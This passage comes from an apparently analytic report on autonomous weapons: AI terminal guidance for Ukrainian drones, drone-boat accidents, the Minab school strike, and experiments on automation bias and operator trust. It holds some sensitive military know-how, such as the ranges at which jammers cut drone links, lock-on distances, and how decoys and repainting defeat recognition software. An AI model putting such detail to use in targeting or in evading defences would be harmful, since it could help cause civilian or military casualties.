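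Elish's argument matters for any rule that operators must know a system's limits. Such a rule is reasonable if the operator can learn the limit beforehand, recognise during the mission that the system has reached it, and still respond. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes met most of these conditions, because he had the correct altitude in front of him and a direct line to the captain. But he was also handling radio reports on both the air and surface battles, and Fogarty thought this combination of duties had weakened his ability to judge the aircraft for himself.

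The Tornado's crew met none of the conditions, because they had no cockpit indication that their IFF had failed. The Patriot crew are a harder case, because they knew that no reply had come and could have waited. But they would have needed to know that a friendly jet with a failed IFF could look like an anti-radiation missile as it came in to land, and they had been trained to trust the symbol on the screen. Placing a duty on that crew would have been fair only if the people who set the criteria also had a duty to tell them about this resemblance.

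## What has been observed in recent wars and field trials

Public evidence on the autonomous functions that armed forces used in 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from manufacturers, soldiers and the journalists who interviewed them. Most of it concerns one function in Ukraine, guiding a small drone through the last part of its attack. For most of these functions, the public has nothing comparable to the evidence from the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns, where investigators could question the crews and, for the Vincennes, replay the ship's data tapes.

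### How a drone finishes an attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed through goggles, usually to crash it into a target. It needs a radio link to the pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut this link within about 200 to 300 metres. With terminal guidance, the drone can start its final approach outside the jammed area and steer itself to the target without the link.

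The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how a pilot uses Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot flies normally until a target comes into view, then places a square cursor over it and checks a close-up in the corner of the screen. When the pilot selects "pixel lock", the software takes over and steers the drone towards the object, following it if it moves. The pilot can override the software as long as the link to the drone holds, but if the link fails, the drone continues towards the object.

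Under the American definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot has selected the target. But the pilot gives the software only one object in the picture at one moment. Neither account mentions the pilot entering a boundary, a time limit or a list of forbidden objects. Those limits depend only on the crew's judgement before release. In an attack near the village of Borysivka, for example, a navigator compared the camera image with a digital map before the pilot released the drone at a warehouse. The drone lost contact on the way down and hit an outside wall.

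Nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. Underdog's early versions could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could do so from 2,000. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, this lengthened the longest approach after lock-on from about 14 seconds to 72. In that time a civilian car could pull up beside the target, or a crew could climb out and surrender, so the pilot has to predict events further ahead.

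Some systems also do part of the target selection. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said that his guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. He can mark a point while still two or three kilometres from a car, and the system will adjust its aim to the car. This makes aiming easier, but if two vehicles are close together, the software could select the one the pilot did not intend.

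Ukraine's long-range drones get far more instruction. CSIS found that a flight plan usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and one operator described receiving 15 to 20 pages on each target. The drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine is very unlikely to let these drones choose their own targets soon, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

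Russia may have used autonomous weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites reports that Russian forces were launching drones that select their own targets and strike without an operator's authorisation, at a rate of 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. In 2026 CSIS judged that no one had fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U had come closest. Neither source gives figures for how often the drones chose the wrong target.

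### Hit rates with and without guidance

The published figures suggest a very large improvement.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Forecast |
| CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with makers and soldiers |
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, guidance manufacturer, 2025 | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
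| Jakub Jajcay, drone team member, 2025 | 43% | No figure | His own team's sorties |

The official's forecast of 80% appeared in a Reuters report that The Christian Science Monitor carried in 2024, before anyone reported the figure as a result. Azhnyuk, who gave his figures to the Kyiv Independent, founded The Fourth Law, a company that sells guidance modules. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

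The most useful baseline comes from Jajcay (2025), a volunteer with nothing to sell. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* reports the results of his team's sorties over six months. The drones had no terminal guidance. In 43% of sorties the drone hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, the Ukrainians' own jammers about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

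If guidance had turned every sortie lost to radio trouble into a success, the team's success rate would have been 80%. So the manufacturers' figure is possible, but close to the best that guidance alone could have achieved for this team. Some of the jammed drones presumably lost contact before the pilot had seen a target to lock on to. Others would have hit without exploding, as happened in about 10% of Jajcay's sorties.

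Reported success rates depend on how missions are counted almost as much as on the technology. Jajcay's 43% falls to between 20% and 30% if the total includes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. A brigade that counted all requested missions before it received the modules, but only launched missions afterwards, would record a big improvement even if the modules had no effect. Pilots also decide when to use the lock, and if they save it for clear, isolated targets, its hit rate will be higher than it would be across all their missions.

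Soldiers' opinions are more mixed than the figures. Technicians in one of Ukraine's most sophisticated brigades told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press it was "raw, unfinished tech". But Mex said his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI targeting. Both views can be true, because AI guidance can be worse than a good pilot with a working link but still far better than any pilot who has no link.

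Adoption has also grown quickly since some of the harsher judgements were made. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that guidance spread to medium-range drones in 2026 and that these began striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly that spring. Armies at war seldom keep using tens of thousands of devices that don't work, so this is fair evidence that guidance is useful. It is no evidence about whether the drones can tell military targets from civilian ones, because a strike on a civilian car counts as a hit if the pilot marked that car.

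### Where the lock fails

Distant targets are hard to recognise with cheap cameras because they fill few pixels. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers a strip 1,000 metres across, so a tank seven metres long spans four or five pixels. At 100 metres it spans 22. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A narrower field of view puts more pixels on the tank but shows the pilot less of the surroundings. Better sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive to fit to a drone that will destroy itself.

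A simple tracker also loses a vehicle that drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, because it follows a patch of pixels that the vehicle no longer matches. Azhnyuk says his company's newer software recognises the vehicle itself, so it keeps track of it. CSIS found that fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras, and the pilot who called the technology raw said it coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Smoke is probably a problem too. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (2026), a German developer says he expects his software to match top pilots in smoke soon, which implies that it did not yet do so.

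A drone's target lock can also shift to another object. The Institute for the Study of War reported that footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The reason can't be determined from the footage. If an ambulance had been parked there instead, this would have been an unintended engagement, even though the operator had chosen a lawful target.

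Both armies also try to cause such errors with inflatable tanks and false artillery. CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. The software may work against some decoys and not others, and this may change from month to month. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that the Russians then repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match stored images.

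The software still cannot make the hardest distinctions. Much of Ukraine's huge store of drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, and Bondar told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that programs could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes how Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, puts an orange frame around anything that could be friend or foe. An officer in a command post can take a second look at the framed object, but a drone that has lost its link cannot refer an uncertain case to a person.

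### Software that changes within weeks

Manufacturers retrain their models on recent footage to keep up with new camouflage and decoys. *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper based on interviews with Ukrainian and Australian experts, reports that each cycle of tactical adaptation takes weeks. Hardware also changes, and one interviewee said pilots can't master any one platform because they constantly fly different airframes.

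This improves the software but makes the pilot's experience less useful. A pilot may have learned that the drone loses its lock when a truck passes under trees. An update may fix that but introduce a new weakness, such as switching the lock to a second truck, which she will discover only by losing a drone or hitting the wrong vehicle. If her first ten attacks after an update all succeed, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%, and only for the conditions she flew in. The software may be updated again before she has made 50 attacks.

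Pooling results solves much of this problem. If 200 pilots each make ten attacks with the same software version, they produce 2,000 results, which is plenty to reveal a common fault. But someone has to record the version, conditions and outcome of each attack, and send the findings back to the pilots before the next update. Manufacturers gather comments from the front, which gives them a broader view of the software's weaknesses than any one pilot has, but they have commercial reasons not to publicize what they learn.

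### Trials that went wrong

Field trials should be easier to learn from than combat because the organisers know what they planned, but the conditions can be undemanding. In NORDA's demonstration for the New York Times, a drone repeatedly chased down a car that tried to evade it. The test took place in daylight, at low speed, with an unbroken line of sight and no other traffic. The following cases went less smoothly.

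| System | Expected conditions | Conditions met | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2 reconnaissance drone, Ukraine, 2022 | Little or no jamming | Heavy Russian jamming | Fixed radio frequencies |
| BlackSea drone boat, US Navy test, 2025 | Tow behind a crewed support boat | The towed boat suddenly accelerated | Software failures and human error |
| Saronic and BlackSea drone boats, California, July 2025 | A showcase of the Pentagon's leading drone boats | One boat stalled and another hit it | Software failures and human error |
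| D4 attack drone, Ukraine, 2025 | Finding a car from another drone's photographs | Light rain | Blurred camera |

Of the four, the X2 was the most clearly mismatched to the conditions it was used in, though it was not part of a trial. Skydio told CSIS that it had designed the drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, which were meant for places like Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone could not change frequency, so Russian jammers easily cut its link. The company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that resists jamming.

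The boat accidents are less well explained. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during the California test in July 2025, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another rammed it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea built the two boats, but Reuters did not say whose stalled. Video shows the moving boat hitting a wave just before the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). In the towing accident a few weeks earlier, the support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

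One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy would not comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with one supplier, L3Harris, without giving a reason, so the pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

Both accidents happened outside the task the boats were there to demonstrate. Designers who concentrate on how a boat patrols may give little thought to what it should do under tow or when the boat ahead stops suddenly. A specification should cover these situations too. For a towed boat, the simplest rule is that nobody attaches a line until the engine is physically unable to start.

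The Kyiv Independent reported that rain sent the D4 drone off course for about 20 minutes during a trial. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the car it was searching for. Waiting was reasonable on a training field, but in combat an armed drone that was off course for that long could fly well outside the area its commander had approved.

Fewer results are available from 2026. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, although the software had been trained on footage of Russian tanks in fields. He blamed the models' training but didn't give a miss rate or say which conditions were worst.

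### The school at Minab

In the gravest case from the 2026 war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. The missiles probably worked as designed. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

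A Tomahawk flies to a place that planners have chosen, and at Minab the military's information about the site did not match what was there. A preliminary American inquiry traced the attack to outdated targeting data, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but those preparing the strike missed the note, and the military's systems did not share data with one another. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

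The role of AI is less certain. The Decoder reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, contained Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline goes well beyond that by naming a single cause. Public accounts don't establish whether the software proposed the school, ranked it or only passed on an old entry, or which human checks people skipped because of it.

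Staff working by hand from the same records could have made the same mistake. They would have caught it only by checking newer information. An interviewee told The Intercept (2026) that staff are supposed to corroborate each target and check it as close to real time as possible. Staff are less likely to do this when software produces targets faster than people can check them.

The strike on the school in Minab supports Bondar and Mande's argument that target-selection software needs its own limits. Even a perfect specification covering only the missile would not have prevented the strike. A limit on the age of the information would have helped, such as a rule against striking a site without a recent image of it.

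The independent investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay in releasing them to failures that went back years and involved many layers, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The review was still unreleased in September, so these findings come from leaks.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the third day of the war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake, and all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) pointed to Patriot's software as a possible cause, a natural suspicion after Patriot's failures in 2003. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (2026) reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter. Binnie's *Iranian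 F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reported that Iranian pilots claimed in June that their raid had caused the confusion. No finding has been published, so the role of automation is unknown and the incident should not count as another Patriot failure.

### Successes, accidents and missing totals

Selective publication can badly distort a hit rate. Suppose a drone hits in half of 1,000 attacks, and its users publish one in five hits but only one in a hundred misses. The public will see 100 hits and five misses, an apparent success rate of 95%, although every video is genuine. Jamming adds a further bias for guided drones. When it cuts the link, the drone stops sending pictures, so its crew learn the result only if another drone is watching. Another drone was watching at Borysivka, but it could not show whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

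Press coverage can make autonomous boats seem less reliable than they are, because the press reports accidents, such as one boat leaping over another, but rarely reports uneventful hours at sea. The Navy has not published how many hours the boats ran, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether two accidents in a few weeks is a high rate.

Honest counts can also mislead if readers apply them too widely. The Australian Army Research Centre points out that units facing little jamming and units facing heavy jamming reach opposite conclusions about the same drone, and each is right about its own conditions. One of its interviewees accuses Jajcay of drawing "totally wrong conclusions" from a team outside the main command system. The criticism is fair to the extent that his 43% describes one team in one sector, and it applies equally to Azhnyuk's evidence from a single brigade.

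Even for the most promising uses, the total number of attempts is missing. Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report that Low (2026) reposts. AI guidance ought to do well at this task because the target profile is narrow and few civilians are in the way. But the report does not give the number of attempts. For comparison, Russia launched about 5,300 such drones in October 2025 alone.

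Evidence is scarcest on civilian harm. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of such harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets. An error introduced by software would probably appear in them as faulty intelligence or a mistaken identification.

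## Experiments on how people rely on automated aids

Experiments can show how people would act with different advice or a better warning, which the record of a strike can't. Experimenters give similar people the same task, change one thing and compare the results. Most of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error). People can also rely on a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

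### Nine thousand adults and a little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the wings and tail of pictured aircraft whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after they answered, an adviser recommended an answer and they could change theirs. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI, described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

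Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the recommendation came from an AI, the chance of a change varied with the participant's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. In the raw data, people with close to the average score changed their answers most often. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

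Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%, and someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve therefore shows who defers to an AI, but is only indirect evidence of who defers too much. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the least AI background were right about half the time when deciding whether to accept the AI's correction, while those with the most were right nearly 70% of the time.

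Very few participants were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment also compared people already at different points on the scale and didn't train anyone, so it can't establish that a short course on AI would move wary recruits into the over-reliant middle. It does give armed forces a reason to check for over-reliance after such a course.

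### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

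Those percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. On both measures, cadets made the error about half as often as the public.

It is less clear why the cadets and the public differed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. Other differences between the groups might also explain the gap. The public came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and were better at the task to begin with (77% correct during practice, against 52% for the public). Background in AI did not significantly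 predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. But the statistical model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it was poorly suited to detecting a curve like the one in the larger study.

The paper also reports that cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. That label is doubtful because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

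How well tested the adviser was said to be influenced cadets much more than the public. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6% for one described as still in testing, while the rates for the young public were almost equal. Relying more on better-tested systems is sensible, and West Point tries to teach it. In the experiment, however, both advisers were right or wrong at random, so the description carried no information, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. Soldiers are in a similar position when they take a system with an excellent test record in the desert into snow.

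### What calibrated trust requires

An operator whose trust is calibrated relies on an aid as much as the present conditions warrant, so she needs to know what those conditions are. Suppose an aid that labels vehicles as military or civilian is right 95% of the time in open desert and 60% of the time in towns. The operator divides her work equally between desert and towns, and working alone she is right 80% of the time in both. The aid's average accuracy across her work is 77.5%.

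The operator needs to decide whom to believe when she and the aid disagree. If the aid's accuracy is a and hers is p, the chance that the aid is right in a disagreement is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

provided that military and civilian vehicles are equally common, each party is equally accurate on both, and their errors are independent.

| What she knows | Aid's accuracy | Chance the aid is right in a disagreement | Better answer |
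|---|---|---|---|
| She is in the desert | 95% | 83% | The aid's |
| She is in a town | 60% | 27% | Her own |
| Only the average | 77.5% | 46% | Her own |

An operator who knows only the aid's average accuracy should overrule it whenever they disagree, so she is right 80% of the time, the same as without it. If she follows it in the desert and overrules it in towns, she will be right 87.5% of the time. She still does better than 80% if she identifies the setting correctly more than about 57% of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but attacking a civilian vehicle is usually worse than letting a military one pass.

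Designers sometimes instead use the rule of thumb that automated aids help people when they are right at least 70% of the time and hinder them below that. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that the 70% figure combines a wide variety of studies and needs closer examination before anyone applies it to finding and identifying targets. The threshold must also depend on the user. An aid that is right 60% of the time would mislead this operator in town, but it would help someone who was only guessing.

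### Telling people how often an aid errs

Some of the most relevant experiments concern combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. One design works like aircraft IFF, in which a soldier's rifle sends a query and a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target is identified only as "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed, as the Tornado's did.

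Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated aid of this kind, whose reliability differed between parts of the experiment. They told half of the participants how reliable it was each time. They measured response bias, or how readily a person judges a target to be hostile, as distinct from how well that person can tell friends from enemies. Soldiers should be readier to fire on "unknown" targets if nearly all of them are enemies than if a third are friends. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

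The sample was small, with twelve people in each group. Participants who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but believing that it was reliable was not by itself associated with greater reliance, so a number on a card may not be enough to change what a soldier does. The informed group also had a figure that was correct for the conditions they were in. In the example of the desert and the town, a card showing "77.5%" would have been accurate but would not have helped a soldier choose when to follow the aid. Even with a correct rate for "unknown" targets, a soldier can't use that rate to identify which of them are friendly.

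In later Canadian tests, researchers told soldiers how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to pick out a soldier rather than a civilian. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands says that people who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This is troubling because someone who hears that a detector reports soldiers too often ought to give those reports less weight. Hollands adds that participants still detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

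Showing operators an aid's current confidence may be more useful than telling them its average reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly a simulator in icing conditions with an aid based on a neural network. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. However, experiments with such estimates have had mixed results, and in some of them people continued to distrust the aid. The method also requires a confidence figure that is right for the conditions, which the Air Force's missile-finding program lacked.

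### Explaining why an aid errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies that tested the effect of telling people why an automated aid makes mistakes. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

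Explaining to students why the aid might err restored their trust in it and made them rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve that trust. This makes sense because a student who learns that the aid can mistake a human-shaped shadow for a soldier finds its errors less baffling, but still doesn't know how often it makes them or whether it has made one on the slide in front of her.

The result from Dzindolet and colleagues is therefore a reason to be careful with general explanations, since one that only makes the system seem reasonable may be worse than none. It doesn't count against explanations that tell the user what to look for, such as "It confuses shadows with people, so check any detection beside a tree when the sun is low." A warning about the seeker's flaw would help the commander in the harbour example in the same way.

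### Meeting failures in training

A group in Berlin has tried letting people experience an aid's mistakes before they depend on it. Participants supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Checking takes effort because each reading disappears after ten seconds and participants also have two small side tasks.

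Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid and warned all of them that it could fail. Half also encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In the test, these participants checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis than those who had only been warned, and participants who accepted wrong diagnoses tended to have checked little. But encountering wrong diagnoses in training did not make participants more watchful when the aid gave no alert, and they still relied on it to detect faults.

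Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. About half of 23 engineering students trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest trained with one that caught them all. As before, all the students received a warning. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight students and two students, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

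At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Earlier experience of missed alarms made no difference to how many did so.

| Failure met in training | Checked more while the aid was silent | Checked its diagnoses more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | No | Yes |
| Missed alarms | Yes | No |

This is encouraging in one way, because it suggests people can trust one function of a machine and doubt another. It also means training has to cover each kind of failure separately. An air-defence crew that has practised dealing with false missile tracks may be no better prepared for a real missile that the radar doesn't show.

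When the aid missed a second fault during the test, 22% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice, nearly the same as in the other group. Experiencing one real failure had made them more alert to the aid's errors than the warning had. Learning this in a simulation harms no one, but a missile crew may learn it by shooting down a friendly aircraft.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the largest experiment of the series, with 88 engineering students. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, 20.4% accepted this last diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one.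 Only 11 students in total made this error, so the size of the benefit of seeing an early failure is uncertain.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation at that point and asked participants what they had seen. Six of the 11 had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw, and one could report the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway. A rule that operators must open the right display before approving an attack would catch only the failure to look, and a computer log would record the other five as having checked properly.

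Students who saw the aid fail early also rated it as less trustworthy, and their ratings were slow to recover as it went on working. Their doubts did no harm in this experiment, because they still accepted the aid's correct diagnoses after checking them. A crew with the same doubts but only a few seconds to check might ignore a real missile.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Although this appears to contradict the results of the three Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, the two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had experienced a failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The experiments are consistent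 with the review's conclusion about instructions, because every participant was warned and many still made the error.

These experiments don't show how long people benefit from having experienced an aid's failure. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the benefit was still present after two hours and twenty correct diagnoses. None of the studies retested participants a month later, but a missile crew may go to war several months after training.

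### Experienced, tired and reluctant users

Students who learned a simulation a few days earlier might lack the expertise to catch a machine's mistakes. The best test of this explanation comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

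| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment closely resembles a system moving into an environment where it performs worse, because the suggestions went from perfect to 70% right without notice. But a move from desert to town changes what the operator sees, whereas nothing in these mammograms would have warned the radiologists that the suggestions had become less reliable.

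*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants identified people as enemies or civilians in a simulation where mistakes could be lethal, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. They were also more willing to change their first answer when it was wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy.

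That reluctance is somewhat reassuring for a strike on a village, where the worst outcome is usually an attack on civilians. It may not carry over to air defence, where the crew believes it will die if it holds fire. The Patriot and Vincennes crews both thought they were under attack, a belief that laboratory experiments do not reproduce.

Experimenters can study fatigue by testing people at hours when they are normally asleep or alert. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), participants searched for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. Their use of the marks was reasonably well calibrated and did not change when they were tired. But the marks did not improve their performance when they were alert, and tiredness made participants more confident about false alarms. An operator who feels sure of a false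 alarm has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so requiring operators to ask when in doubt gives the least protection at the end of a long watch.

### How far the results apply to combat

The Berlin students were randomly assigned to training with or without failures, so the failures very probably caused the difference in their later checking. There is no strong reason to think that soldiers' attention differs enough to eliminate the effect, and the review by Parasuraman and Manzey found the same biases in novices and experts.

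The share of participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75% across the earlier Berlin experiments, according to Reichenbach and colleagues, even though the task and laboratory were the same. A rate that varies this much in one simulation shouldn't be used to predict how often a missile crew would make the same mistake. Still, the results suggest that a person who must approve each attack will catch some of a machine's errors but miss a substantial share, even after a warning and with the evidence a few clicks away.

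Some laboratory conditions probably make people perform better than they would in war. People become complacent mainly when several tasks compete for their attention, and the survey showed its aircraft pictures one at a time. Laboratory aids also fail far more often than a fielded weapon should. People whose advice is wrong half the time have many chances to become suspicious, while a missile-defence system may work properly for months. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reichenbach and colleagues saw no such effect between five and twenty correct diagnoses, but twenty is very few compared with the number an operator could see in a year of duty.

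Other features probably make people look worse. Survey respondents have little reason to concentrate, and most had never tried to recognise an aircraft before, whereas crews know their equipment, train together and can question one another. The cadets' lower error rate suggests that selection, training or motivation reduces errors. Cadets are the closest to soldiers of any large group tested so far, but they are students in their early twenties who answered a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit. Most experiments with serving pilots and drone operators have involved a few dozen people or fewer, which is too few to detect anything except large effects.

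CSET's *Trusted Partners* points out that much of the research on trust concerns older automation or expert systems, and notably less concerns AI or autonomous systems. In many of the newer experiments, the "AI" is a script that gives right and wrong answers on a schedule. This makes results easier to compare, but real recognition software fails in clusters, for example on every vehicle under trees. An operator could learn such a pattern but could not learn to predict errors that an experimenter has placed at random. Studies with random errors may therefore underestimate how well people could learn a system's limits.

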